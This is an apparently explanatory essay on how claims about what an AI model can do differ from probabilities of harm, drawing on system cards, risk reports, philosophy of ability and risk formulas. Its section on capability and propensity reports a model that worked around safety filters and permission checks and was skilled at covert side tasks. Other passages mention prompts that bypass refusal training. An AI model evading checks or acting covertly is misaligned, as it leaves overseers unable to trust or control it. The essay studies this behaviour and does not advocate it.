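# Capability claims and outcome probabilities in AI safety reasoning

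## Two kinds of claim about AI risk

People who assess the risks of artificial intelligence make two kinds of claim about a model. A capability claim is that a model, or a person using it, can do something under stated conditions, such as "This model could help a novice make a known biological weapon." An outcome probability is the chance that a stated harm happens in a stated period under stated conditions, such as "There is a 1 percent chance that somebody makes such a weapon with this model's help within the next year." Much writing on AI safety starts from a capability claim and ends with a judgement of how much harm to expect.

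Either sentence can be true while the other is false. Suppose the model can teach a novice the necessary steps, but its developer's filters stop nearly all such conversations, and hardly anyone with access to the model wants a weapon. Then the capability claim is true and 1 percent is far too high. Now suppose the model is useless to novices because it makes mistakes they cannot catch, but it saves a trained virologist months of work. Then the claim about novices is false, but if even a handful of trained virologists want a weapon and have access to the model, 1 percent may be about right or too low.

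Published documents rarely state both claims so clearly. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, came close in September 2026 with its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a report on its tests of the new model. In the summary, Anthropic judged that the model "could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background synthesize a known weapon". The body is more hedged. Anthropic found it difficult to say with full confidence whether the model meets that threshold, so as a precaution it treated the model as meeting it. The company believed that its protections made catastrophic risk from such weapons "low, but still not negligible", but gave no percentage or time period.

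Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimates a baseline yearly chance of 0.15 percent that a lone attacker or a very small group starts an epidemic with an engineered virus. The estimate rises to about 1 percent if future AI systems reach certain levels of ability and nobody adds further protections. Those systems are hypothetical, so the 1 percent figure is not an estimate of the risk from Mythos 5.1. It does illustrate how much a capability claim can differ from an outcome probability, because nearly a million people would be able to engineer such a virus in that scenario, yet the yearly chance of an epidemic would be about 1 percent.

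Safety engineers have long distinguished claims about capability from claims about the probability of outcomes. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) gives priority to ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide for safety standards, which defines risk by the probability and severity of harm to people. A test score alone does not establish risk under this definition, because it doesn't show how many people will try to cause harm, what will stop them or how bad the result would be.

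### Four kinds of document

Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model can do things that would help cause severe harm, such as breaking into a computer network or troubleshooting laboratory work with a virus. Developers run many of these tests on their own models. Academics and outside organisations build and publish others. METR, for example, tests how well AI agents carry out realistic tasks on their own. *FUSE* (2026), which proposes a common framework for such tests, objects that existing ones mostly cover a single developer or a single capability, so nobody can combine the results into one profile. The results usually inform decisions about whether to release a model and with which protections. Anthropic ran most of its tests of Mythos 5.1 in-house and also considered external testers' findings when deciding whether to launch it. An evaluation supports only a limited capability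 claim. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a good score on a reasoning task does not establish that a model can plan or use tools reliably, and that the result matters only if the tested abilities carry over to the settings in which harm would happen.

A scaling policy, also called a frontier safety framework, is a developer's own set of rules for its most advanced models. It specifies in advance which test results will require the developer to investigate further, add protections or hold a model back, so it guides decisions about further development as well as release. Most frameworks rely on capability thresholds, according to an *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. These are levels of ability at which a model may pose an unacceptable risk unless the developer takes further measures. A risk threshold, which limits the probability and size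 of harm, would address risk more directly, but the Forum considers such limits hard to apply while probability estimates remain unreliable. A company can therefore cross a capability threshold and act on it without anyone having estimated how likely the harm is. Companies can also choose what to test for without such an estimate. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a framework under which a capability counts as plausibly dangerous if it is "possible to identify a causal pathway for a severe harm". That seems a fair reason to monitor a capability, but it doesn't establish how often anyone will follow the pathway through to the harm.

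A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. The developer normally writes it, and the company's leadership, a regulator or an outside reviewer can use it to decide whether the system may enter or stay in service. Anthropic's risk reports are similar. For each danger, Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) describes the threat, the models' abilities and the company's protections, then gives an overall rating such as "very low". On that basis, the company concluded that its continued development and deployment of AI passed a cost-benefit test for society. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers misaligned models (models that act on aims their developers did not intend) in a chain of numbered claims, including that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the company has considered enough of the ways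 in which things could go wrong. A reviewer can challenge such an argument claim by claim. METR (2026) reviewed the part of the February report in which Anthropic argued that catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development was very low.

Of the four kinds of document, only forecasts routinely include a numerical outcome probability. Independent researchers write many of them, often with help from subject experts and superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of predicting events. Righetti, a researcher at GovAI, drew on past cases of bioterrorism, comparisons with other fields, interviews and a forecasting survey, then asked six subject experts and five superforecasters for their own estimates. Their median estimates were somewhat lower than Righetti's, rising from 0.1 to 0.6 percent a year. They were also very uncertain, with a range of 0.1 to 3.3 percent for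 the higher figure. Righetti intended the numbers for people who must weigh a safeguard's costs against its benefits before a model goes on sale, and left that decision to them.

### Threat models, elicitation, safeguards and propensity

Each of these documents needs a threat model, a description of who or what could cause harm with a model, and by what steps. *FUSE* treats one as a precondition for calling any capability dangerous. Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5.1 shows why, since the same tests of the same model supported a "yes" under one threat model and a "no" under another. Anthropic treated the model as able to significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree who want a known weapon. It judged the model unable to replace a missing specialist on a well-resourced team that wants a new kind of weapon, which few specialists can design. Other threat models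 involve no malicious person, only an AI system that takes harmful actions inside an organisation that relies on it. The International AI Safety Report 2026, as summarised by the think tank IISD, lists threat modelling among the practices of sound risk management, along with capability evaluations and incident reporting. However, Ziosi and colleagues write that most organisations do not systematically list the ways in which people might misuse their systems.

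Elicitation is the prompting, tools, training and effort that testers use to get a model's best performance. A low score may have more to do with the test than with the model. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on tasks related to known weapons, refusals lowered its scores, so for several of those tasks the company reported scores from an earlier version without the usual training against harmful requests. Results also depend on the user's skill. Anthropic asked its science fellows to play the attacker, and they found that they needed their expertise to phrase questions that got useful answers. A less knowledgeable tester might have judged the same model less capable.

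Safeguards are measures, such as filters, access limits and monitoring, that keep people from using a capability for harm. They can lower the probability of harm without changing the capability itself. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents two products that use the same model. Fable has strong safeguards on biology and cybersecurity and is open to everyone, while organisations in those fields have to apply for Mythos.

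A failure of safeguards raises the risk. For eleven months, until April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on the platforms where outside contractors gave feedback on its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. After taking this into account, the company raised its rating of the risk that its models had posed in February from very low to low. It did so because it had learned more about its own protections, while the models' abilities were unchanged.

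Capability is whether a model can do something, and propensity is how often it does it in given circumstances. The system card for Mythos 5.1 has evidence of both. In capability tests, the model was among the best Anthropic had examined at completing covert side tasks without detection. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of the model, it found cases in which the model had worked around safety filters or permission checks. These made up less than 0.01 percent of the outputs it monitored, and Anthropic judged that they served the user's task and no independent goal. Estimating how likely sabotage is requires both findings. When the threat is a human attacker, the equivalent of propensity is how often people try.

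### Two opposite errors

One error is to treat "could" as "probably will". A reader who learns that a model can help with a weapon, or merely that its developer cannot rule this out, might expect an attack without asking who would attempt one or what obstacles they would face. The opposite error is to treat "has not" or "failed the test" as "will not". A reader might conclude that there is nothing to fear because no such attack has happened, or because the model did badly on an evaluation.

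A claim about what could happen can be mistaken for a claim about what will happen. RAND's *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* describes guidance from AI models on recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA, and concludes that models can already guide motivated users towards biological weapons. That conclusion is a capability claim, while the title is a claim about increased risk. It is easy to accept that the risk increases if at least some motivated users exist and can access the models, but the guidance does not show by how much. The title also does not imply that an attack is likely.

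Mistakes of this sort waste effort and burden some people who pose no threat. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that in August 2026 Anthropic reduced Claude Fable 5's blocks on biology requests by about 85 percent. The company wanted fewer false positives, i.e. blocks on harmless requests, and it kept its bar on work such as virology and toxicology. Strict filters may still have been the right choice while Anthropic was unsure of the danger. But they also stopped biologists from getting answers to harmless questions, with little benefit if the danger was never likely.

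Credibility is also at stake. Katelyn Jetelina, who writes a public health newsletter, discussed warnings from AI researchers and executives in *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (Portside, 2026). One researcher had put the chance that AI wipes out humanity by 2030 at over 10 percent. Jetelina asked whether this was accurate, a ploy to promote the technology before a stock market listing, or a distraction from other problems, and guessed that the truth was somewhere in the middle. The researcher may have had good grounds for the number, but readers who have seen bare possibilities presented as forecasts have little reason to look for those grounds, and they may ignore a later warning that deserves attention.

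A model's failure on a capability test is some evidence that it is safe, but doesn't establish that it is. Mythos 5.1 had few new ideas, showed poor strategic judgement, and made errors that only an expert would catch. Anthropic judged that these weaknesses kept it from replacing a leading weapons specialist, but still restricted access to its more advanced biology capabilities. That seems right, since the judgement concerned one threat model and one standard of help, and a team that already has a specialist might find a weaker assistant useful.

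The absence of a catastrophe does not mean that nobody was trying to misuse Anthropic's models. Between December 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic (2026) disrupted malicious operations in seven areas, including biological misuse. A lack of recorded misuse is also weak evidence when nobody is monitoring. On the contractor platforms, the setting that disabled Anthropic's filters had also disabled logging, and about 50,000 people had access. When the company eventually searched the transcripts, staff found no clearly concerning misuse, and Anthropic thought it very unlikely that the gap had raised real-world risk. Even so, The Next Web quotes the company as seeing an increased likelihood of "other, similar issues unknown to us". The search gave some reassurance about those conversations but could not rule out problems where Anthropic had not yet looked.

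The two errors also differ in how easy they are to correct. A developer can loosen an overcautious filter within months, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, but no one can undo the deaths from an epidemic. Righetti estimated that an engineered virus, if it took hold, would likely kill 2.5 million people, with a range of 100,000 to 10 million. Harm on that scale can justify precautions against an unlikely event without making the event more likely.

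## What "the model could do X" means

The claim that a model "could" help to make a weapon can mean several things. It may mean that nothing in logic or the laws of nature prevents it, that the model has the ability, or that a person would be able to make the weapon with the model's help. It may also mean that the writer doesn't know enough to rule it out. Each of these claims needs different evidence, and the last depends on the writer's knowledge as much as on the model.

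### Four senses of "could"

"An AI system could shut down a country's power grid by breaking into the control software" is a very weak claim if it means only that the scenario is logically or physically possible, because then it is true as long as the scenario contains no contradiction and breaks no law of nature. Under the company framework quoted earlier, a capability counts as plausibly dangerous once somebody can identify a causal pathway to severe harm, which is only a slightly higher bar.

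The claim "The model can find and exploit a flaw in an unpatched server" ascribes an ability to the model. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on abilities, being able to do something plausibly requires that it be possible, but many things are possible for people who aren't able to do them. Someone who has never touched a piano might hit all the right keys of a sonata by luck, but we wouldn't conclude that they can play it.

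Anthropic's statement that Mythos 5.1 "could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background synthesize a known weapon" is about what a person could do with the model. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) distinguishes "the model is able to do X" from "this user is able to do X using the model". For example, inexperienced programmers might be able to create malware with a model that cannot create malware by itself.

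"We cannot rule out that the model could evade our monitoring" states an epistemic possibility. On a traditional view in the philosophy of language, "it might be that p" means roughly that some relevant person or group does not know that p is false. So two laboratories with different evidence can disagree about what might be true of the same model, and both can be right. More testing can remove an epistemic possibility without changing the model. A developer that has run no tests can truthfully say "we cannot rule it out" about almost any capability, which matters because some companies use "cannot rule out" as a trigger for precautions.

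A text can shift between these senses while using the same word. Suppose a report contains this invented passage: "We could not rule out that the model could help a novice grow a dangerous virus. Since the model could help a novice do this, a terrorist could use it to start an epidemic. Such an attack could happen within a year." The first sentence describes inconclusive tests. The second treats the model's ability to help a novice as established and infers that a terrorist could start an epidemic, though the terrorist may not have the other things an epidemic requires. In the third, "could" sounds like a forecast, but the only evidence is still the inconclusive tests.

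Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 is a milder example of this ambiguity. Anthropic treated the threshold as met only as a precaution, which supports something closer to "may be able to help, for all we know". But the summary says "could meaningfully help", which a reader would naturally take as a finding about ability. The precaution may well have been right, but a forecaster who took the summary at face value would be more confident in the model's ability than Anthropic was. It often helps to replace "could" with "is able to" or "may, for all we know," and see which version the evidence supports.

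### "Can" as compatibility with the facts

The standard philosophical account treats these senses as variations on one idea. In *Paradoxes of Time Travel* (1976), David Lewis proposed that something can happen if it is compatible with certain facts, and that the context determines which facts count. An ape can't speak Finnish because of its larynx and nervous system. Lewis's were no obstacle, so relative to those facts he could speak it. But he had never learned Finnish, so relative to a larger set of facts that includes this, he couldn't.

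The linguist Angelika Kratzer developed the idea into a theory of meaning in *What 'must' and 'can' must and can mean* (1977), defining "must" through logical consequence and "can" through compatibility. In the later version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, "S can do A" is true if S does A in at least one possible world (a complete way things might be) that fits the relevant facts and ranks at least as high as the alternatives on some relevant standard. So "can" means that the thing gets done under some suitable conditions. The possibility is physical if the relevant facts are the laws of nature, and epistemic if they are what the speaker knows.

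Setting the ranking aside, anything compatible with a set of facts is also compatible with any smaller set contained in it, but the reverse doesn't always hold. Adding facts can therefore only remove things from the list of what a model can do. If a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, are enough for it to write a working computer worm, then it can write one relative to its weights. It doesn't follow that the model can write one for a customer, because that larger set of facts includes the developer's filters. A developer and a critic who argue about whether the model "can" do this may agree on every fact and differ only over which ones to count. Lewis advised choosing either set of facts and keeping to it.

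The set of relevant facts should not include the eventual outcome. In Lewis's main example, a time traveller called Tim lies in wait to shoot his grandfather in 1921. Tim has a good rifle, plenty of practice and a clear line of fire, so by any ordinary standard he can do it. He fails, because his grandfather lived until 1957, but the reason may be as ordinary as a sudden noise. Lewis concluded that the failure does not prove Tim was unable, since success takes luck as well as ability. If the outcome counted as a relevant fact, nobody could ever do anything that they don't in fact do. A reader who sees a year pass without harm and infers that a model could not have helped anyone cause it is also counting the outcome as a relevant fact.

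Philosophers still dispute the account. In *Concluding Notes on "The Paradoxes of Time Travel"*, Garrett (2026) objects that if "compatible" means logically compatible, Lewis gets his own example wrong, because it is not contradictory to speak Finnish without having learned it, or even for an ape to speak it with an ape's larynx. The obvious fix is to include the laws of nature in the relevant facts, including those governing how animals learn and speak. That seems good enough for AI evaluation, although it makes the account more complicated.

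A more serious problem is that this account counts lucky success as ability. An unskilled darts player hits the bullseye in some possible world that fits all the facts about the player's arm and eyesight, so on this account the player can hit it. Anthony Kenny, whose examples the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also discusses, pointed out that someone handed a pack of cards face down can pick a card that is red or black, but can't pick a red one or a black one on request. If "can" required only one suitable possible world in which the person succeeds, the person would be able to pick at least one of the colours on request, because any card they pick is red or black. Similarly, a model can answer a request for a password with a string that is either right or wrong, but this is no reason to think that it can produce the right one. One response is to require success across a range of similar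 worlds instead of just one.

### What it means for a model to "try"

Harding and Sharadin build on this work, largely through the example of Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. Anyone who tests Kevin has to choose which vases to show him, what counts as a right answer, and background conditions such as the lighting and how long he may look. For a language model, the tasks might be adding pairs of two-digit numbers, with the correct sum as the standard of success. The background conditions would include the wording of the prompt, the method for choosing each word from the model's scores, and any tools or filters. Harding and Sharadin define the model itself as the trained function that takes in a list of tokens (words or pieces of words) and scores every possible next token, and they count everything else as background.

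They start from what they call the orthodox analysis, which they think most machine learning practitioners already hold. On this analysis, a model is able to do X if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably does X across a range of tasks.

To show why "reliably" is needed, Harding and Sharadin imagine a model called UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks every token at random. UNIFORM has some chance of giving any answer that a real language model gives. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, its chance of giving a particular ten-token answer is about 1 in 10⁴⁷. If one possible success were enough for an ability, UNIFORM would be able to pass the bar exam and design a vaccine. They hold that very few ability claims are true of it.

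The phrase "some set of background conditions" is needed because competence differs from performance. Kevin will do badly when the lights go out, but he keeps his ability. Language models are very sensitive to such conditions. A model may do much better if the prompt includes worked examples or an instruction to reason in steps, and even a change in how software cuts text into tokens has raised scores on one set of abstract puzzles. A model that fails under one set of conditions may therefore still succeed under another. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory behind AI evaluations, describes a family of statistical models from educational testing that allows for both slips and lucky guesses. If a test-taker has mastered the skills that question i requires, the chance of a right answer is 1 − s, where s is the chance of a slip on that question. If the test-taker hasn't mastered them, the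 chance of a right answer is g, the chance of a lucky guess.

Reliable success under good conditions can still be a coincidence. Kevin might have seen all the vases before and memorised which ones were fake, or he might be sorting them by wear, if the forgeries happen to be in worse condition. Real models have succeeded in both ways. Harding and Sharadin cite research on BERT, an early language model, whose high scores on a test of logical inference came largely from three simple rules of thumb, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. It did worse on examples where those rules gave the wrong answer. Other researchers found that GPT-4 had largely memorised a standard set of questions about cause and effect.

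Harding and Sharadin's solution is to add a condition. A model is able to do X if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds at X whenever it "tries" to do X. They do not assume that models have intentions. A model tries to do X, in their sense, when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at doing X. They propose a test with two parts:

- If the tester changes the input in a way that matters to X, the output changes.
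- If the tester changes the input in a way that doesn't matter to X, the output stays the same.

Suppose a user asks a model for 23 + 34 and it answers 57. If it is adding, its answer should change when the user replaces 23 with 24, and stay the same when the user asks for "the sum of 23 and 34". If the user had first told the model to output 57 whatever the question, it would fail the first test, because it would still answer 57 after the change to 24. If the user had asked for a random number between 50 and 60, the model could fail the second test, because its answer might well change when the user reworded the request. In both cases, the correct answer doesn't show that the model can add.

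To evaluate a model, the tester runs many tasks under several sets of conditions and discards the outputs that were not attempts. The model has the ability if, under at least one set of conditions, it reliably succeeds in the remaining attempts. Harding and Sharadin warn against confident conclusions when a model tries on only a narrow range of tasks. Separating attempts from successes also helps explain why different prompts work. Harding and Sharadin suggest that worked examples help partly by getting the model to try the right task, while an instruction to reason in steps raises its chance of success once it tries.

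They acknowledge that the two-part test has limits. For translation, almost any change to the input matters, so the second part cannot be applied. Behaviour alone may also not show which explanation is best, and then researchers may have to examine the computation inside the model. The test seems to suit short answers best. Nearly any edit to the prompt would change the wording of a page of laboratory instructions, and a tester would have to judge whether the substance had stayed the same.

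### General and specific abilities

A trained tennis player who is miles from a court has the general ability to serve, but lacks the specific ability, which also requires a ball, a racket and somewhere to play. Harding and Sharadin make a similar distinction between what a model can do in general and what it can do in the setting where people use it. If a perfect filter blocked every harmful output of a certain kind, the model would keep its general ability to produce those outputs, but the model and filter together would lack it. They compare this to a vase in thick bubble wrap, which a person can break in general but not while it is wrapped. No real filter is perfect, but Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are an actual example of models with the same general abilities and different safeguards.

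It is also possible to have an ability in one setting without having it in general. If Kevin has memorised every vase that a particular auction house sells, he can do the job there without being able to detect forgeries elsewhere. Similarly, a model that has memorised its test questions is useful to someone who only asks those questions. Which ability matters depends on the threat. The risk of misuse by ordinary customers depends on what the model can do with its filters on, while the risk from theft of the model's weights depends on its general ability, because a thief doesn't have to install the filters.

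### Objections to conditional analyses

The idea that being able to do something means you would succeed if you tried is much older than AI, and so are the objections to it. Suppose a good golfer tries an easy putt and misses. It is then false that the golfer would have succeeded by trying, yet a good golfer surely can make such a putt. Harding and Sharadin's version avoids this problem because it requires reliable success, and a good golfer sinks most easy putts. Romy Jaster makes a similar proposal, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that someone is able to do something if they succeed in a high enough proportion of the relevant situations in which they intend to.

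Keith Lehrer's objection is harder to answer. Lehrer imagined someone with a pathological aversion to red sweets, perhaps because they look like drops of blood. If this person chose to take a red sweet from a bowl, they would succeed. But they can't bring themselves to choose one, so they seem unable to take one. Other philosophers have replied that a person is able to do something only if some action is practically available to them by which they would do it. This gives the right answer about the sweets, but it relies on an unexplained notion of availability, which looks a lot like ability. Kearl and Wallace, in a paper forthcoming in *American Philosophical Quarterly*, make this point against the best recent conditional theories, arguing that these theories take for granted the ability to perform basic actions.

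That is a problem for anyone trying to explain what ability ultimately is. It seems less serious for someone evaluating models, who only needs a workable way to tell attempts from other outputs. Lehrer's objection matters more in practice, because developers train models never to attempt certain things.

### Four hard cases

Consider a model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts. On the simple compatibility account it can do the task, because it has done it. On the orthodox analysis it cannot do the task if each attempt is judged alone, but it might be able to if the conditions allow many attempts. If attempts are independent and each has a 0.1 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is about 63 percent for 1,000 attempts and over 99 percent for 5,000. An attacker who wants code that breaks into a program can run every attempt and keep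 one that works, so the model plus an automatic check can do the task reliably. The same success rate is nearly useless if checking each attempt takes two weeks in a laboratory.

The cause of the failures matters too. The 1,000 attempts may have been at 1,000 different tasks, one of which the model always solves while it never solves the others. In that case, repeating a task would not change the result. Or 990 of the outputs may have been refusals, so that the model succeeded in one of the ten attempts it actually made.

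Harding and Sharadin note in a footnote that for some harmful capabilities, such as producing hate speech, people may be concerned if there is any situation in which the model does it. They infer that the threshold for reliability depends on the capability. But if any chance of success were enough, UNIFORM would qualify again, because it might produce any slur or recipe. So the threshold must be above zero, though it can be very low. And if it depends on how bad the harm is, two evaluators could agree that a model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts and still disagree about whether it has the capability. It seems better to report the rate and argue separately about what rate is tolerable. Hate speech is also a special case, because a single abusive message can hurt its reader immediately, whereas one correct recipe among 999 wrong ones helps only a user who can tell which one is correct.

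Some models succeed at a task only after fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. Harding and Sharadin treat the fine-tuned model as a new model, so strictly speaking its success shows only what the new model can do. But if the fine-tuning took very little computing power compared with the original training, they regard the success as indirect evidence that the original model already had the ability. They suggest that the amount of computing power needed could measure how hard an ability is to bring out. Like Lewis with Finnish, the model before fine-tuning may be able to do the task relative to its basic equipment but not relative to its training so far. For risk, whether the original model counts as having the ability matters less than who can fine-tune it and how much that costs. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone with the money and skill can try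 to fine-tune the model.

Training from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and further training favours the ones they prefer, makes models much less likely to attempt harmful tasks. Harding and Sharadin argue that it usually leaves the underlying ability intact, because it involves very few updates to the model's parameters compared with earlier training, further training easily reverses it, and clever prompts get around it. So a model that refuses every ordinary request may still be able to do what it refuses to do. But if it refuses under every condition the testers try, they have no attempts to score and can't use the conditional analysis to judge whether it has the ability. Anthropic avoided this problem with Mythos 5.1 by reporting some scores from an earlier version without the usual refusal training. This was sensible, though Harding and Sharadin would call that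 version a different model.

If the training worked so well that no prompt could get the model to try, the model would resemble the person who can't choose a red sweet. Harding and Sharadin accept that people would then want to say the training had removed the ability, even though it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried. They suggest amending the account to ask whether the model has any practically available route to the harmful output, which they would measure by how probable such outputs are. Availability then comes in degrees, and a harmful output with a one-in-a-trillion chance is unavailable for most purposes.

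Finally, a model may succeed only with an expert user. If the expert put the difficult part of the answer into the prompt and the model repeated it, the output is no evidence that the model can solve the problem. If the expert only asked a better question, the model does have the ability, but a novice who doesn't know what to ask or can't recognise a mistake may be unable to use it. In that case, "the model can do this" is true, but "a novice can do this with the model" is false. "An expert can do this with the model" is also true, but it may not matter, since the expert might have managed alone.

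### What a capability claim must specify

*Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) defines capability as "what the AI system can do under a stated evaluation protocol". That is a good start, since it forces evaluators to state their conditions, but a protocol may leave out who will use the model and what success costs them. Before anyone can infer much from a capability claim, they need to know:

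- The task, and what counts as success. "Help with a virus" could mean explaining a page of a textbook or finding the fault in a failed experiment.
- The conditions, including the version of the model, the prompts and tools, any further training, and whether the filters were on.
- The success rate, with the number of attempts, the share of refusals, and whether the successes were spread across tasks or confined to a few.
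- The user, including what they already know and whether they could tell a good answer from a bad one.
- The cost of a success in money, time and computing power, including the cost of checking the failures.

An invented claim that meets this standard might be: "With its filters off and web access on, the model gave biology graduates a correct plan for this task in 30 of 100 attempts, with no refusals, and the graduates needed about a day and $200 to check each plan." Someone estimating the risk can start from that claim and ask how many such graduates would want the plan, whether the filters would stop them, and how much a correct plan would help them.

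## What a capability implies about the probability of harm

An outcome probability needs as much detail as a capability claim. "There is a 1 percent chance of an AI-assisted attack" could refer to one model or all models, to the next year or the next century, and to an attack that kills thousands or one that hurts nobody. A complete version would state the event, the period, the possible attackers and the safeguards, as in "There is a 1 percent chance that during 2027 somebody without a biology degree kills at least 100 people with a pathogen they made with this model's help, if the developer keeps its current filters." With the same independent 1 percent chance in each of ten years, the probability over the whole period would be almost 10 percent.

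Even this version includes an attacker who used the model but would have succeeded without it. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) defines absolute risk as the total amount of risk, and marginal risk as the difference from some baseline, such as a world in which the attacker has no AI model. Forecasters should state which of the two they are estimating.

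Probabilities can be frequencies or degrees of belief. If 14 of every 1,000 attempts at some crime succeed, the 1.4 percent success rate is a frequency, which anyone with good records can check. But there are no past AI-assisted epidemics to count, so a forecaster who gives one a 1 percent chance of happening next year is reporting a degree of belief, meaning how confident they are given their evidence. Degrees of belief can still be better or worse. When a good forecaster gives events a 1 percent chance, about one in a hundred of them happen. Most probabilities of AI catastrophe are degrees of belief. Ziosi and colleagues note, for example, that there are no relevant historical data on loss of control over AI systems.

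Expected harm is the probability of an event multiplied by the average damage if it happens. RAND's *Estimating Terrorism Risk*, a monograph on how the US government should divide counterterrorism money between cities, defines risk as the expected damage per year. Suppose an epidemic has a 1 percent chance of starting each year and would kill 2.5 million people on average, Righetti's central estimate for an engineered virus. That comes to 25,000 expected deaths a year, although in most years nobody would die. RAND acknowledges the engineer Yacov Haimes's objection that averages often misrepresent the risk from rare and extreme events. It still uses averages, partly because estimates of the extremes depend so heavily on assumptions.

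### An upper bound but no useful lower bound

Let C be the claim that a model can do X, and let H be the event that harm comes about through the model's doing X. H cannot happen unless C is true, so the probability of H given that C is false is zero. It follows that

P(H) = P(C) × P(H given C),

and since no probability is greater than 1, P(H) cannot be greater than P(C). Someone who is only 5 percent confident that a model can do X should be at most 5 percent confident that harm will come about in that way.

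A model's capabilities alone do not imply a lower bound on the probability of harm that is much above zero. If a developer keeps a dangerous model on a computer with no network connection and deletes it after a week, the chance of harm is close to zero. If the developer instead publishes the same model for anyone to download, the chance might be high. The model has the same abilities in both cases, so a lower bound based only on those abilities would have to hold in both, and would therefore be close to zero. RAND similarly holds that people pose a threat only if they have both the intent and the capability to do damage.

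The upper bound depends on a strict reading of "cannot". A success rate of one in 1,000 may be too low to count as an ability, but high enough for an attacker who can make thousands of attempts. The probability of harm is zero only if the model won't do X under any conditions that anyone creates during the period, including further training by someone who has the weights.

Even then, the zero applies to only one route to harm. A model that can't design a virus might still help someone buy one, and an attacker might succeed with textbooks alone. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) therefore includes a separate claim that its imagined AI assistant can add to the risk only by helping novices along one pathway. The paper supports this claim with experts' assessments of capability tests. If the experts have overlooked a pathway, even a perfect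 argument about the novice pathway would not show that the assistant is safe.

### Attempts, success and safeguards

RAND calculates the risk from a given kind of attack by multiplying the chance that it occurs, the chance that it does damage if it occurs, and the expected damage if it does. For the misuse of an AI model, the chance of success also depends on whether the attacker gets past the safeguards. If attackers whom the safeguards stop carry on without the model, then

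expected successes per year = a × [b × s₁ + (1 − b) × s₀],

where a is the expected number of attempts per year, b is the share of attackers who get past the safeguards, s₁ is the chance of success with the model's help and s₀ is the chance without it.

Suppose that an attempt has a 1 percent chance of success without the model and a 5 percent chance with it, and that 10 percent of attackers get past the safeguards. The expected number of successes per attempt is 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.014, compared with 0.010 if the model did not exist. The number per year depends on how many people try:

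| Expected successes per year | 0.1 attempts a year | 10 attempts a year |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 0.001 | 0.10 |
| Model with safeguards | 0.0014 | 0.14 |
| Model without safeguards | 0.005 | 0.50 |
| Added by the model with safeguards | 0.0004 | 0.04 |

The model is equally capable in both columns, but the expected number of successes differs by a factor of 100 because the columns assume different numbers of people who want to cause harm. No test of the model could show which assumption is closer to the truth.

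When the expected number of successes is small, the probability of at least one success is close to that number. With exactly 10 independent attempts, each with a 1.4 percent chance of success, the expected number is 0.14 and the probability of at least one success is 1 − 0.986¹⁰, or about 13 percent.

The example also shows why "with the model's help" is ambiguous. Of the 0.014 successes per attempt, 0.005 come from attackers who used the model. Those attackers would have had 0.001 successes without it, so the model is responsible for only 0.004. Counting every success by attackers who used the model would overstate its effect by a quarter.

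This assumes that the model does not affect how many people try. If news of what it can do raised the number of attempts from 10 to 15 a year, expected successes would be 0.21 a year, more than twice the 0.10 without the model. Most of the increase would come from the extra attempts. Safeguards can affect attempts too. RAND points out that terrorists adapt to security measures and may turn to less protected targets, so strict filters on one company's model might lead some attackers to use another company's.

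A further assumption is that the attackers who get past the safeguards are no more capable than the rest. Suppose instead that one attacker in ten has scientific training and succeeds 41 percent of the time with the model's help, while the others succeed 1 percent of the time with or without it. The average success rate with help is still 0.1 × 0.41 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.05, or 5 percent. If the trained attackers are also the ones who get past the safeguards, the safeguards don't lower this rate, because the model would not have helped the 90 percent of attackers they block from using it.

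Correlations like this are a general problem for formulas that multiply averages. In terrorism research, they can even reverse the ranking of targets by risk. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, argues that such formulas can fail to direct money to where it would reduce risk most. Developers can avoid the problem by estimating the factors separately for each kind of attacker and adding up the results, but they often lack the data to do this.

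Clymer and colleagues model safeguards as a delay for attackers. In their model, a novice's chance of success rises with the time t spent on an attempt, and novices differ in how much time they are willing to spend. The risk is a × D × the average of p(t), where D is the expected damage per success and p(t) is the chance of success after time t. Suppose a novice would reach a 5 percent chance of success after four weeks with an unprotected model, and would need three more weeks to get around the filters. With filters, the novice reaches 5 percent after seven weeks, or never if they give up after five. This seems more realistic than assuming that a fixed share of attackers get through, because persistent people do find ways around filters.

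Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. It assumes that the number of attempts each year is fixed, that attempts are independent of one another, and that the AI affects risk only by changing how much time an attempt takes. They accept that some of their assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can make all of them conservative, so that any error overstates the risk.

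### Absolute and marginal risk

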